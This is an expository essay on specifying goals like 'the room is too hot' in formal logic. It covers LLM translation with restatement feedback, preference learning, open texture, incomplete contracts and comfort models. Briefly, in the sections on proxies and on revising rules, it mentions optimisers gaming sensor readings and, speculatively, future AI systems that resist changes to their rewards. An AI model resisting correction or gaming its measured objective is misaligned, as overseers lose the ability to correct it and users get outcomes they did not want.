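The two signs of a wrong formula, inconsistency and the restatement, are also fairly weak for STL. Wang and colleagues measure how often each one ranks a wrong formula as more suspicious than a correct one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. For formulas written by GPT-5.2, inconsistency scores 0.66 and the restatement scores 0.63. Both score about 0.87 for a different translator that writes formulas about spatial relations.

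A formula counts as "wrong" here if it differs from a reference formula, so somebody must already have decided what "too hot" means in the 199 examples. A translator that writes 26 °C every time is consistent, and "keep the room at or below 26 °C" is a plausible restatement of the owner's words, so the filter could easily pass that formula even if the owner wanted 24 °C. Wang and colleagues also mention ConformalNL2LTL, which builds a formula through a series of questions and refers the uncertain ones to a stronger model or to the user.

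### Reading the formula back

Ye and Yin point out that questions asked before translation can't catch a mistake made during translation. This happened in the ClarifySTL example. If someone had read the final formula back as "x₂ stays below 0.5 from second 0 to second 30", the user would probably have objected.

In Ye and Yin's own system, a translator writes a formula and a separate program restates it in ordinary language. The user accepts the restatement or says what is wrong with it, and the translator tries again, for up to ten rounds. In the example of the projector blind that had to stay closed for five minutes, the first formula was restated as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user, who never saw any STL, replied that it had to stay closed throughout, and the second formula was right.

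The restating program is given only the formula. If it also had the original requirement, it might describe what the user wanted instead of what the formula requires, and hide any translation error. Ye and Yin expect restating to be much more reliable than translating, because a formula already specifies its thresholds, time limits and logic exactly. They compare the arrangement to an electronic amplifier with feedback, in which an accurate feedback circuit can make up for an inaccurate amplifier.

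The researchers tested seven models on 500 requirements for driver assistance, drones, smart homes and warehouse vehicles. Of the 500 requirements, 335 were complete, 122 came from cases where an earlier formula had been wrong, and 43 were underspecified. In a separate study, people supplied 40 requirements and tried each with all seven models.

| Model | Correct at first attempt | Accepted within ten rounds | Corrections per requirement | Accepted by people, out of 40 |
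|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 | 25 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 0.32 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 | 39 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 | 37 |

The smallest model could hardly use the corrections. The two largest got about 89% right on the first attempt and needed only one correction for every five requirements.

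The gains depended on the content of the corrections. On a smaller set of cases, Ye and Yin replaced the corrections with only a message that the formula was wrong and the model should try again. Qwen3.8-Max got 89.9% right with this message and 99.5% with real corrections. The 7B model got 50% and 76%, respectively.

The first two columns of the table measure slightly different things. The first counts formulas that matched the intended meaning, while the second counts formulas that an automatic judge accepted. The judge was a panel of three language models that compared the restatement with the requirement and decided by majority. A simulated user wrote the corrections.

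The judge seems to have been accurate. Experts reviewed 634 of the formulas it accepted and confirmed 629, or 99.2%. When Ye and Yin made it less accurate, so that it wrongly accepted 10% of bad formulas, the 7B model's acceptance rate rose to 92%, but the share of its formulas that were correct fell from 76% to 62.5%.

The 43 underspecified requirements matter most for the room. Qwen3.7-Max failed on 55 requirements at the first attempt, and missing information could explain as many as 43 of those failures. After the corrections, only four requirements remained unaccepted, so at least 39 of the 43 got an accepted formula. But an expert had already written a complete version of each of the 43, which both the simulated user and the judge could see, so the simulated user only had to pass an existing number to the translator.

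The study with people came closer to testing real intent, because the participants decided whether a restatement was what they meant. They accepted a formula in 202 of the 280 sessions, and most of the failures came from the three small models. They accepted one in 154 of the 160 sessions with the four larger models, after 102 corrections in total.

Acceptance still doesn't prove that a formula is right, as Ye and Yin acknowledge, because the user accepts a description of the formula, and the description can be wrong. One requirement applied whenever solar generation was greater than household demand. The translator produced the correct formula on the first try, but the description used "not equal to" instead of "greater than" in all ten rounds, so the simulated user kept rejecting a correct formula.

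Errors also occur in the other direction. Another requirement was that whenever the driver presses the hazard switch or the car places an automatic emergency call, the hazard lights must start flashing within half a second. After seven rounds the judge accepted this formula:

(switch → F[0,0.5] flash) ∧ (call → F[0,0.5] flash)

Here ∧ means "and". The printed formula has no "always" in front, so it applies only at the start of the record. If the driver presses the switch a minute later, the lights can stay off without violating the formula. In English, "if the driver presses the switch, the lights flash" sounds like a standing rule, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed.

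No flight could satisfy a second accepted formula, which is for a drone that has to reach an altitude between 78 and 82 metres and stay there for five minutes. The formula requires the drone to be outside this band until it is inside and stays inside. By the paper's definition of "until", the first condition must still hold at the moment the second becomes true, so the drone would have to be inside and outside the band at once. A slightly different definition, which many researchers use, avoids the contradiction. These two cases took seven and eight rounds, so they were unusually hard and don't refute the experts' 99.2%. But a program that checks whether a formula can be satisfied might have caught the second problem, and a user who read only the restatement probably wouldn't have.

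Even a faithful restatement leaves out how the machine measures things. In Ye and Yin's example, a robot can't look for "a blue ball" until somebody decides which camera to use and how blue the ball must be. Similarly, the parent of the baby in the sun could accept "the room stays at or below 26 °C" without realising that the temperature is measured by a sensor in the shade.

People may also accept a suggested number too easily. An owner who agrees to "at or below 26 °C" might have agreed just as readily to 25 °C. Ye and Yin's system tries to prevent this by asking for a missing value without suggesting one, but owners often find it difficult to produce a number unaided.

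### Choosing between outcomes

Many people who can't name a threshold or a weight can still say which of two afternoons was worse. Suppose afternoon A was at 27.0 °C for 8 minutes, afternoon B was at 26.2 °C for 15 minutes, and the owner's discomfort depends on the degree-minutes above some starting temperature s. If s is between 25 and 26.2 °C, A scores 8 × (27 − s) and B scores 15 × (26.2 − s). The scores are equal when s is about 25.3 °C, and A is worse when s is higher. An owner who says A was worse therefore reveals that their starting temperature is above 25.3 °C.

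This assumes that the owner answers perfectly consistently, and real people don't, especially when two outcomes are nearly as good as each other. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians, allows for this. It gives each outcome a score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the scores:

P(first chosen over second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second))

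Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a large difference gives a probability close to 0 or 1.

Suppose a program that learns from the owner's choices starts with a weight of 3 for each degree-hour above 26 °C and 10 for each euro. This values a degree-hour at €0.30. The owner can choose between an hour at 27 °C, which scores −3, and an hour at 26 °C that costs an extra €0.32, which scores −3.2. The warm hour scores 0.2 higher, so the model's probability that the owner will choose it is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 0.55.

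But the owner chooses the cool hour, which had a probability of 0.45 under the current weights. If the weight for heat were 5 instead of 3, a degree-hour would be worth €0.50, the warm hour would score −5 and the cool hour would have a probability of 0.86. The choice is about 1.9 times as probable under the higher weight, so it is evidence for that weight. A learning program searches for the weights that make all the recorded choices together most probable.

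Doubling both weights doesn't change what the controller does, but in the Bradley-Terry model it raises the probability that the person picks the warm hour from 0.55 to 0.60. The overall size of the weights represents how reliably the person picks the outcome that suits them better.

Learning from people's choices is risky if they prefer something dangerous. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, observe that most such methods assume people prefer safe options, although users may not judge safety reliably. They start from an STL formula that defines what is safe and learn only how much each of its parts matters. Their program multiplies the robustness of each part by a positive weight. A positive weight can't make negative robustness positive, so no set of choices can make behaviour that breaks the formula score higher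 than behaviour that satisfies it.

This property suits a medicine cupboard, but it could frustrate the owner of a bedroom. Suppose the formula has a limit of 26 °C, and the owner repeatedly prefers a quiet night at 26.5 °C to a loud one at 25.5 °C. The program has to rank the loud night higher every time. The owner's choices are evidence that the limit is wrong, but the method can adjust only the weights, so someone still has to set the right limit beforehand.

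### Imaginary patients and pandemics

Most methods that learn from people's choices have to show them something that happened, such as a video of a robot. This is impractical if producing a bad example would hurt a patient. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a system that works entirely with imagined outcomes.

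First, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation about the task, one playing a person with a stake in the result and the other a facilitator. They agree on a few measurable quantities and a likely range for each. For pandemic restrictions, the quantities might be the share of people in a critical condition, the strictness of the rules and the hospital capacity.

EARS then creates outcomes by picking random totals within those ranges. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call these imagined trajectories, although each is only a short list of totals with no day-by-day record. For example, the person might choose between few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown and more cases with looser rules. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two quantities, to make them easier to compare. EARS generates many pairs and shows the person the one whose answer is most uncertain given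 their earlier choices. It learns a weight for each quantity from the answers.

The researchers tested EARS on three simulated tasks: giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, setting pandemic restrictions, and controlling automated cars on a motorway. Each task had two alternative goals, each with a known "true" reward function that EARS had to recover. To measure success, they ranked 500 simulated runs by the true reward and by the learned one, then compared the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

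In the comparison closest to ordinary use, a language model read a written description of the goal and then either answered EARS's questions or wrote the reward function directly. Each description had two versions. The realistic version was meant to resemble what a careful person might write. For one pandemic goal, it recommends strict measures only if critical cases are "becoming significant". The detailed version, written by a model that had seen the true reward, includes exchange rates. For the same goal, it equates a rise of one percentage point in the share of critically ill people with going from no restrictions to the strictest level.

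| Task and goal | Direct, realistic text | EARS, realistic text | Direct, detailed text | EARS, detailed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: protect health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: limit cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic: few critical cases, mild and steady rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: high average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

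Each figure is an average of three runs, and some varied a lot, so the small differences mean little. The large difference is for the first insulin goal, where making many specific comparisons produced a much better result from the same text than writing the formula in one go.

EARS did much worse on the other two goals. One is the pandemic goal with an added penalty for tightening the rules while infections are low, and the other combines traffic speed with safe distances and gentle acceleration. EARS scored only 0.32 and 0.20 on these, even with the detailed text. On the traffic goal with the realistic text, it did worse than direct prompting.

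The chosen quantities were probably not the main problem in the pandemic case. When the answers to 2,000 comparisons came from the true reward, EARS scored 0.73 on the same goal. That score may be somewhat inflated, because the true reward can't be applied directly to an imagined outcome, so the researchers used a substitute fitted to the same 500 runs they used for the test. Still, the gap between 0.73 and 0.32 suggests that the model's answers missed much of the goal, even though the written description gave the exchange rates.

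No people answered these questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. The number of questions could also be a problem, since 2,000 comparisons at ten seconds each would take more than five and a half hours. A household controller with two or three weights would probably need far fewer, but its owner would still have to imagine a week at 27 °C and decide how much they would pay to avoid it.

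### Numbers that people learn by living with them

All these methods assume that the person can give a useful answer when the system asks. An owner who sets up a new air conditioner in March may have no idea how 26 °C will feel in that bedroom on a humid night in July. They will still answer, because the installation won't continue otherwise, and may regret their answer in July. Reading "at or below 26 °C" back to them in March won't reveal the problem, because it matches what they said.

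One reply is to treat the first answer as provisional and learn from what the owner does later. If they get up at two in the morning and turn the cooling up when the room is at 25.6 °C, they have chosen between two outcomes, and they know what one of them feels like. A learning program can use that choice just as it would use an answer to a question. In Eureka's test with the simulated runner, someone also asked for a safer and more stable gait only after watching it run.

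Such choices are harder to interpret than answers to a planned question. The owner may have turned up the cooling because of a fever or a guest. An owner who never touches the controls may be content or may not know how to change the setting.

Learning from experience also requires that early mistakes do little harm. One bad night's sleep is acceptable if it leads to a better threshold. But a patient can't safely experiment with low blood sugar to find out how much they would tolerate, and a government can't wait until it has experienced several pandemics to decide how strict a lockdown should be. This is why EARS relies on imagined outcomes, which means people have to judge outcomes in the cases where they have the least experience.

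## The view that everyday goals cannot be fully written down

An owner who finds the right threshold after a summer of adjustments still has a rule that fits only the situations that came up that summer. People who hold this view think every specification is limited in the same way, however its author arrived at the numbers. They object to treating a specification as a complete statement of what somebody wants, not to writing one.

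People who hold this view make three arguments, about exceptions, measurement and shared background. A related point from software engineering concerns whether anyone could prove that a specification is right.

### Exceptions

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a word has open texture if there could be a case in which neither its established use nor the facts decide whether the word applies. Suppose the cat next door grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and nothing people have said about cats so far settles which.

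Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Gold" isn't vague in ordinary use, but chemists could find a substance that passes every test for gold and also emits a new kind of radiation. More accurate rules can remove vagueness, but nobody can write a rule for a doubt that hasn't occurred to anyone. Replacing "hot" with 26.0 °C therefore removes the vagueness, but situations that the rule's author never imagined could still arise.

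The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, where unforeseen cases are common. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car is a doubtful case. The people who made the rule had decided that quiet mattered more than letting cars in. They had never weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars, so their intentions don't settle the case, and someone has to choose now. Hart thinks rule-makers can't avoid this, because they don't know what the future will bring and so haven't fully settled their own aims. A stricter definition of "vehicle" would only settle such cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

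Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with a harder example, recounted in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008). Some patriots want to put a fully working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. A rule can therefore need exceptions even when every word in it clearly applies. The truck is more relevant to formulas than the toy car is, because 26.1 °C is clearly above 26.0 °C, yet the owner may still not want cooling.

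Take the rule "whenever the room is above 26 °C, it is back to 26 °C within 10 minutes", and suppose its owner adds exceptions as they come up:

- A child with a fever is shivering and wants the room warmer, so the owner adds "unless someone is ill". But some illnesses make heat more dangerous, and for those the exception does harm.
- The owner is baking, and cooling a kitchen against an open oven wastes electricity. The owner adds "unless the oven is open". A week later somebody leaves the oven on and open by mistake, and the cooling stays off all afternoon.
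- Everyone goes out, so the owner adds "unless the house is empty". The motion detector can't distinguish an empty house from one with a grandfather asleep in it.
- The sensor sticks at 22 °C. The room reaches 33 °C, and according to the record the rule holds all day.

With the first three exceptions, and ¬ for "not", the formula becomes:

G((x > 26 ∧ ¬ill ∧ ¬oven ∧ ¬empty) → F[0,10] (x ≤ 26))

As with the traffic rules, the new predicates need their own definitions, and "ill" and "empty" have borderline cases, such as a child with a cold or a house with only a dog in it. The failed sensor needs a separate instruction, such as switching to a second thermometer, because listing it as an exception would suspend the rule just when nobody knows the temperature.

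Exceptions also interact. Four yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 16 ways, and ten can combine in 1,024. The owner doesn't need a separate rule for each combination, but in some combinations the exceptions will conflict. The oven exception suspends the cooling because adults don't mind a few hot minutes, but it would still do so with a baby in the kitchen.

This argument shows that no list of exceptions is complete, but not how often an incomplete list goes wrong. The remaining exceptions probably become rarer as the list grows, since people think of the common ones first. According to Schauer, Hart used the park example mainly against legal scholars who Hart thought exaggerated how uncertain the law is. Hart believed that rules work smoothly in ordinary cases, which are the great majority.

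The stuck sensor is also a different kind of problem from the toy car. The room is definitely above 26 °C, but the controller can't detect this. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating what a word means from what people can know. The distinction is useful here because better equipment can fix a stuck sensor but can't settle what the owner wants in a case the owner has never considered.

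### The sensor and the person

Even if the owner listed every exception, the formula would still be about x, the air temperature at a sensor on the wall. The owner cares about how warm somebody in the room feels. Air temperature is a proxy for that, but humidity, draughts, clothing and heat from the surrounding walls and windows also affect it.

For still air, engineers often estimate the combined effect of air and surfaces by averaging their temperatures. Assume that the surfaces in a bedroom are at 24 °C in the morning and at 32 °C on a sunny afternoon, whatever the air conditioner does:

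| | Air at the sensor | Surfaces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, limit of 26 °C | 26 °C | 24 °C | 25 °C |
| Afternoon, limit of 26 °C | 26 °C | 32 °C | 29 °C |
| Morning, limit of 20 °C | 20 °C | 24 °C | 22 °C |
| Afternoon, limit of 20 °C | 20 °C | 32 °C | 26 °C |

With a limit of 26 °C, the sensor gives the same reading at both times, although the average is 4 °C higher in the afternoon. Lowering the limit to 20 °C solves the afternoon problem but makes the morning too cold. No single limit on air temperature works for both, because the sensor measures the wrong quantity.

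The owner can buy a better sensor that also registers heat from the walls, but it won't detect that the sleeper is under a winter duvet. A wristband that measures skin temperature might, but skin temperature is also only a proxy for the good night's sleep the owner wanted. Asking the sleeper would be the most direct measurement, but it would wake them up.

Making the measured part of a specification more exact can make the result worse. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) takes this point from economics. Paying teachers according to test scores gives them a reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may therefore be better, even though test scores are easy to reward. Likewise, a designer can easily reward a driverless car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating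 other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer may have to weaken the reward for speed so that the car can cooperate with other drivers.

In the bedroom, a controller that also runs the ventilation could hold the air closer to 26 °C by shutting out warm fresh air. If no sensor measures stuffiness, the sleeper may be better off with a looser temperature limit.

This argument is stronger for some controllers than for others. In many rooms, comfort rises and falls with air temperature, so thermostats are useful. The danger is greater when a controller can change a reading without changing what the reading is meant to measure, as experiments with optimisers have shown.

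### A specification as a contract

Economists use the term "complete contingent contract" for an agreement that specifies what each side must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that such contracts are routinely impossible because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't check every fact that matters. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete. The buyer and seller don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

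Some researchers argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons that everyday goals cannot be fully written down. They expect a reward function to leave something out in the normal case, and they think designers should plan for this.

Incomplete contracts still work because people fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that gets a reward for every box it moves across a room. The robot learns its route in a room without obstacles, and later somebody puts a vase in the way. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid by the box walks around the vase. The worker knows that other people would consider the breakage wrong, and that they could lose money or their job over it. They might also feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

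Adding "don't break vases" to the reward doesn't solve this. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But if the injured people regard the vase as sacred and think breaking it will hinder their recovery, it matters again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing out all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can predict which actions the people around them would condemn, and that give those actions a lower value.

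A house-sitter who promises not to let the bedroom get too hot won't leave a ground-floor window open all night. A controller that can open the windows but has only the formula to follow might well open one at two in the morning, because night air cools the room with the least energy.

The house-sitter doesn't have a complete list of exceptions either. So, according to this argument, the machine fails more because it lacks background knowledge, which an engineer might be able to supply, than because of the limits of language or foresight.

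The view may also overestimate how well people can fill in what is left unsaid. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a clause in each of three real contracts and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers chose among four outcomes, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Members of the public were right 55% of the time and lawyers 59%. A clause in a commercial contract is harder to guess than the right way to treat a vase, but people still seem to share broad norms much more reliably than details. A house-sitter would close the window but might not know whether the owner would pay €5 to cool the bedroom for an afternoon.

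### From an informal wish to a formal text

Formal methods can prove that a controller satisfies a formula. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) point out in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that no such proof can cover the earlier step from an informal requirement to a formal statement. They observe that the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the transition between them must be informal.

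Suppose an engineer doubts that "always at most 26 °C" captures what the owner wants. The engineer writes a second, more careful formula and proves that any room that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The proof relates the formulas to each other but not to what the owner wants, so the engineer has the same doubt about the second formula.

Something like this happens in practice. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits specifications that language models wrote for computer programs. Some passed a formal equivalence check but were still wrong, and the defects became apparent only when a model later tried to write proofs.

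De Millo and colleagues also predicted, wrongly, that program verification was bound to fail. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 software modules. But Lahiri agrees with them about the informal step. Both his paper and *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) conclude that only the user can confirm a specification, which assumes that the user has a definite intent to check it against.

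People can find mistakes in a specification even without a proof that it is correct. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated test found the mistake by checking whether the specification would reject wrong answers. The rule "whenever the cooling runs, the room reaches 26 °C within 10 minutes" has the same defect, because a controller can satisfy it by never switching the cooling on.

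Lahiri also describes TiCoder, a system that shows programmers specific inputs and outputs and asks whether each is what they meant. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often when they used TiCoder. So people can get good evidence that a formal specification matches what someone wants, much as they would check any other claim about a person's wishes.

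### Good enough within limits

Defenders of specifications can accept most of this and reply that a specification doesn't have to be complete. An engineer can state that the temperature rule is meant for when everyone at home is well, the oven is closed, the sensor works and the temperature outside is below 35 °C. Shapiro and Roberts similarly say that people make words precise enough for the purpose at hand, even if some open texture remains. De Millo and colleagues remark that engineers never take "reliable" to mean "perfect", since otherwise nobody would build a bridge.

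This is a good answer to the argument from exceptions, provided that the controller can tell when it has left the stated range and has a sensible response. A thermostat, for example, could at least send the owner a message. Designers can easily neglect to plan that response. De Millo and colleagues quote the developers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, who made no special provision for handling errors because verified programs shouldn't have any.

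Stating a range helps much less with the problem of proxies. The sunny afternoon with walls at 32 °C meets every condition on the engineer's list. Adding "and the blinds are closed" would help, but someone has to notice the problem first.

### Revising the rule

A specification can also change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hart describes a similar approach in law, where a legislature can require factories to provide "safe systems of work" and leave a specialist body to define what that means for each industry.

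People who think goals can't be fully written down welcome this reply because it is what they recommend. It deals with many exceptions, since someone can decide about the toy car when it arrives instead of having to foresee it. It also makes the informal step less worrying, because the owner has more than one chance to compare the formula with what they want.

But people can revise a rule only if they notice that something is wrong, and a bad proxy can make the problem harder to notice. If the cot is in the sun, the baby may overheat while the temperature log still shows 26 °C all afternoon. Other flaws may be discovered only after serious harm, such as a burglary through the open window.

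Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider future AI systems that might resist changes to their rewards. They call this part of their analysis more speculative, and it doesn't apply to a thermostat.

### A limit that only prevents the worst

A third reply is that a limit can protect safety without describing the whole goal. Whatever method handles ordinary comfort, the owner can also set a hard upper limit of 32 °C for the baby's cot.

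Hart explains why some fixed rules work so well. The law can simply forbid killing because hardly any other circumstance changes how people judge it, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. Similarly, almost nothing would make a parent accept 32 °C in the cot, but the electricity bill or the noise could easily make them accept 26.1 °C. Even the rule for the cot needs an exception or two, since the fans could spread smoke during a fire.

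This limit can also allow for an imperfect proxy if its maximum error is known. If the cot is never more than 3 °C warmer than the sensor, a limit of 29 °C at the sensor keeps the cot at or below 32 °C. A sensor stuck reading 22 °C has no such maximum, so the owner would need a second thermometer that is unlikely to fail at the same time.

But the limit covers very little. It doesn't settle whether any lower temperature is "too hot", and it does nothing about the ground-floor window, which would need a separate prohibition.

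### Background knowledge from a language model

When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018, a robot typically had little besides its reward function to guide it. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about vases, burglars and sick children, so a controller that consults one before acting has more to go on than the text of its instructions. This is the most direct reply to the argument from contracts.

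Arbel and Hoffman also gave their contracts to six language models, which chose the right outcome 88% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. In one dispute, a family had settled a claim without telling its lawyers, but the hidden clause still entitled those lawyers to their full fee. The best models chose the right outcome in this dispute every time.

Much of that success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. The models were still right 68% of the time when they saw only a contract's title and the dispute. Accuracy fell to 60% when Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the other side. A model is therefore likely to know a rule that nearly every household shares, such as not leaving ground-floor windows open at night, but less likely to guess that this particular family sleeps best at 28 °C.

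Knowing a norm also isn't enough to make a machine follow it. Human workers avoid the vase partly because breaking it would have consequences for them, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that a machine needs some equivalent. If a model classifies the open window as unsafe but the controller's score depends only on temperature and electricity, the window stays open. The designer has to give the model's output a weight in the score or let it block the action, and then decide how often it may override the owner's written instructions.

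A language model can help with exceptions too, since it may recognise a situation that nobody listed. It helps little with a bad proxy unless it has more information, because readings from a sensor in the shade don't show that the sun has reached the cot.

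## Do people have a definite number in mind?

Questions and sensors can only find a threshold that already exists, which affects how much effort is worth spending on them. If a family sleeps best at 28 °C, better measurements could reveal that a controller is wrong to assume 26 °C. But if the owner decided on 26 °C in March only to finish the installation, no survey taken the day before could have found that number.

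### A hidden boundary, many boundaries or a likely one

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. Williamson (1994), in *Vagueness*, applies it to a heap of sand. At some point, taking away one more grain leaves too little sand for a heap, but no one can know which grain that is. In the same way, there would be an exact highest temperature at which the bedroom is not too hot.

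The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness explains why nobody would know where the boundary is. If someone knows that a room at 26.3 °C is not too hot, then a room at 26.4 °C can't be too hot either, because otherwise they would have been right about 26.3 °C only by luck. So nobody can know whether a temperature right next to the boundary is too hot.

Critics find it incredible that loose everyday usage could pick out one exact temperature. They also argue that if there were such a line, it would be odd that people can't sensibly worry that a room has just crossed it. Epistemicists reply that if the room changes from not too hot to too hot somewhere, then someone who bets, for each tenth of a degree, that the boundary is not there must lose one of those bets. So a rational person should give each temperature some small probability of being the boundary, however silly each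 one sounds.

An engineer who accepts epistemicism should leave a margin. If the owner is sure that 25 °C is fine and unsure about 26 °C, a limit of 25 °C is safe, though some of the cooling may be unnecessary. More surveys would measure people's beliefs about the boundary without locating it.

According to supervaluationism, which Fine's treatment of the two bedrooms relies on, usage instead allows many boundaries and selects none of them. In that example, acceptable thresholds run from 24 to 30 °C, so the controller must cool a room above 30 °C and has no reason to cool one below 24 °C. Between those temperatures, the meaning of "hot" doesn't determine whether to cool, so the engineer can choose a threshold for other reasons, such as electricity use or noise. The encyclopedia's entry lists simplicity, usefulness and closeness to existing usage as ways to judge such a choice. By those criteria,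 26.0 °C is a better threshold than 25.87 °C, although neither is more correct as the boundary of "hot".

Supervaluationists accept the sentence "there is a temperature at which one more tenth of a degree makes the room too hot", because it is true for every acceptable threshold. But they have to add that they don't mean any particular temperature, and critics question whether they have then asserted anything.

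According to the same entry, a speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. By this reasoning, an owner who answers a system's question with "by too hot I meant above 26 °C" is laying down a new rule for the air conditioner, not reporting what the words already meant. But the philosophers Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro think competent speakers may classify a borderline case either way without making a mistake. On their view, the owner still chooses the number, but the choice is consistent with what "too hot" means.

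In a more recent account from linguistics and cognitive science, the listener infers the threshold. The listener knows roughly how warm bedrooms usually are and assumes that the speaker wants to be truthful and informative. If "hot" began at 15 °C, nearly every bedroom would be hot and the word would convey almost no information. If it began at 45 °C, nobody would have reason to use it. The listener therefore expects a fairly high threshold for a bedroom and, by the same reasoning, a much higher one for a sauna. The account is Bayesian, meaning that it combines prior probabilities with new evidence, so the result is a probability for each possible threshold.

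Suppose the listener arrives at these probabilities for the temperature at which a bedroom starts to be too hot:

| Threshold | Probability | Chance that a room at this temperature is too hot |
|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 10% | 10% |
| 25 °C | 20% | 30% |
| 26 °C | 40% | 70% |
| 27 °C | 20% | 90% |
| 28 °C | 10% | 100% |

An engineer can use such a table to decide when a controller should start cooling, but the decision also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If leaving a hot room uncooled is as bad as cooling a room that didn't need it, the controller should start when the chance that the room is hot passes 50%, which first happens in the table at 26 °C. If leaving a hot room uncooled is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 25%, so the controller should start at 25 °C.

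The probabilities describe a typical speaker, so they may be a good first guess at what a stranger wants in their bedroom but still be wrong for that particular person.

No experiment could distinguish an unknowable boundary from no boundary at all. But experiments can show how much people differ and how predictable their reactions are, which is more useful for a controller. Indoor temperature is probably the best-measured case.

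### The predicted vote

The standard model of comfort comes from the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger, who based it on climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, mostly of student age. It estimates the average vote of a large group on a seven-point scale: cold (−3), cool (−2), slightly cool (−1), neutral (0), slightly warm (+1), warm (+2) and hot (+3). Engineers call this estimate the predicted mean vote.

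ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the current international standard for the calculation, uses six inputs. Four describe the room:

- air temperature
- the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces
- air speed
- humidity

The other two, physical activity and clothing, describe the people. Engineers measure clothing's insulation in units called clo. A light summer outfit is about 0.5 clo and indoor winter clothing about 1.0.

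Engineering ToolBox's *Predicted Mean Vote Index (PMV)* gives the last step of the calculation:

predicted mean vote = (0.303·e^(−0.036·M) + 0.028) × L

Here M is the heat the body produces, in watts per square metre of skin. L is the thermal load: that heat minus what the body would lose to the room if its skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels. For someone doing seated office work, M is about 70 and the expression in brackets is about 0.053, so each 10 watts per square metre that the body can't get rid of raises the vote by about half a point.

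A second formula converts the predicted vote, V, into the predicted percentage of people who are dissatisfied:

percentage dissatisfied = 100 − 95·e^(−(0.03353·V⁴ + 0.2179·V²))

At a vote of 0, the exponent is zero, so the result is 100 − 95 = 5%. At a vote of 0.5, V² is 0.25 and V⁴ is 0.0625, so the exponent is −0.0566. Since e^(−0.0566) is about 0.945, the result is 100 − 89.8, or about 10%. A vote of −0.5 gives the same figure because the formula treats warm and cool alike.

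Even with every input at its best value, the formula predicts that one person in twenty will be dissatisfied. Fanger counted people as dissatisfied only if they voted at least 2 points from neutral, so this figure excludes anyone who felt only "slightly warm".

Standards turn the percentage into a range by limiting the vote. A common limit is −0.5 to 0.5, which accepts about 10% dissatisfied, and the strictest class allows only −0.2 to 0.2. Applying the full model to seated office work, with 50% humidity, almost still air and surfaces at air temperature, gives these results:

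| | Light summer clothing | Indoor winter clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted vote at 26 °C | 0.4 | 1.0 |
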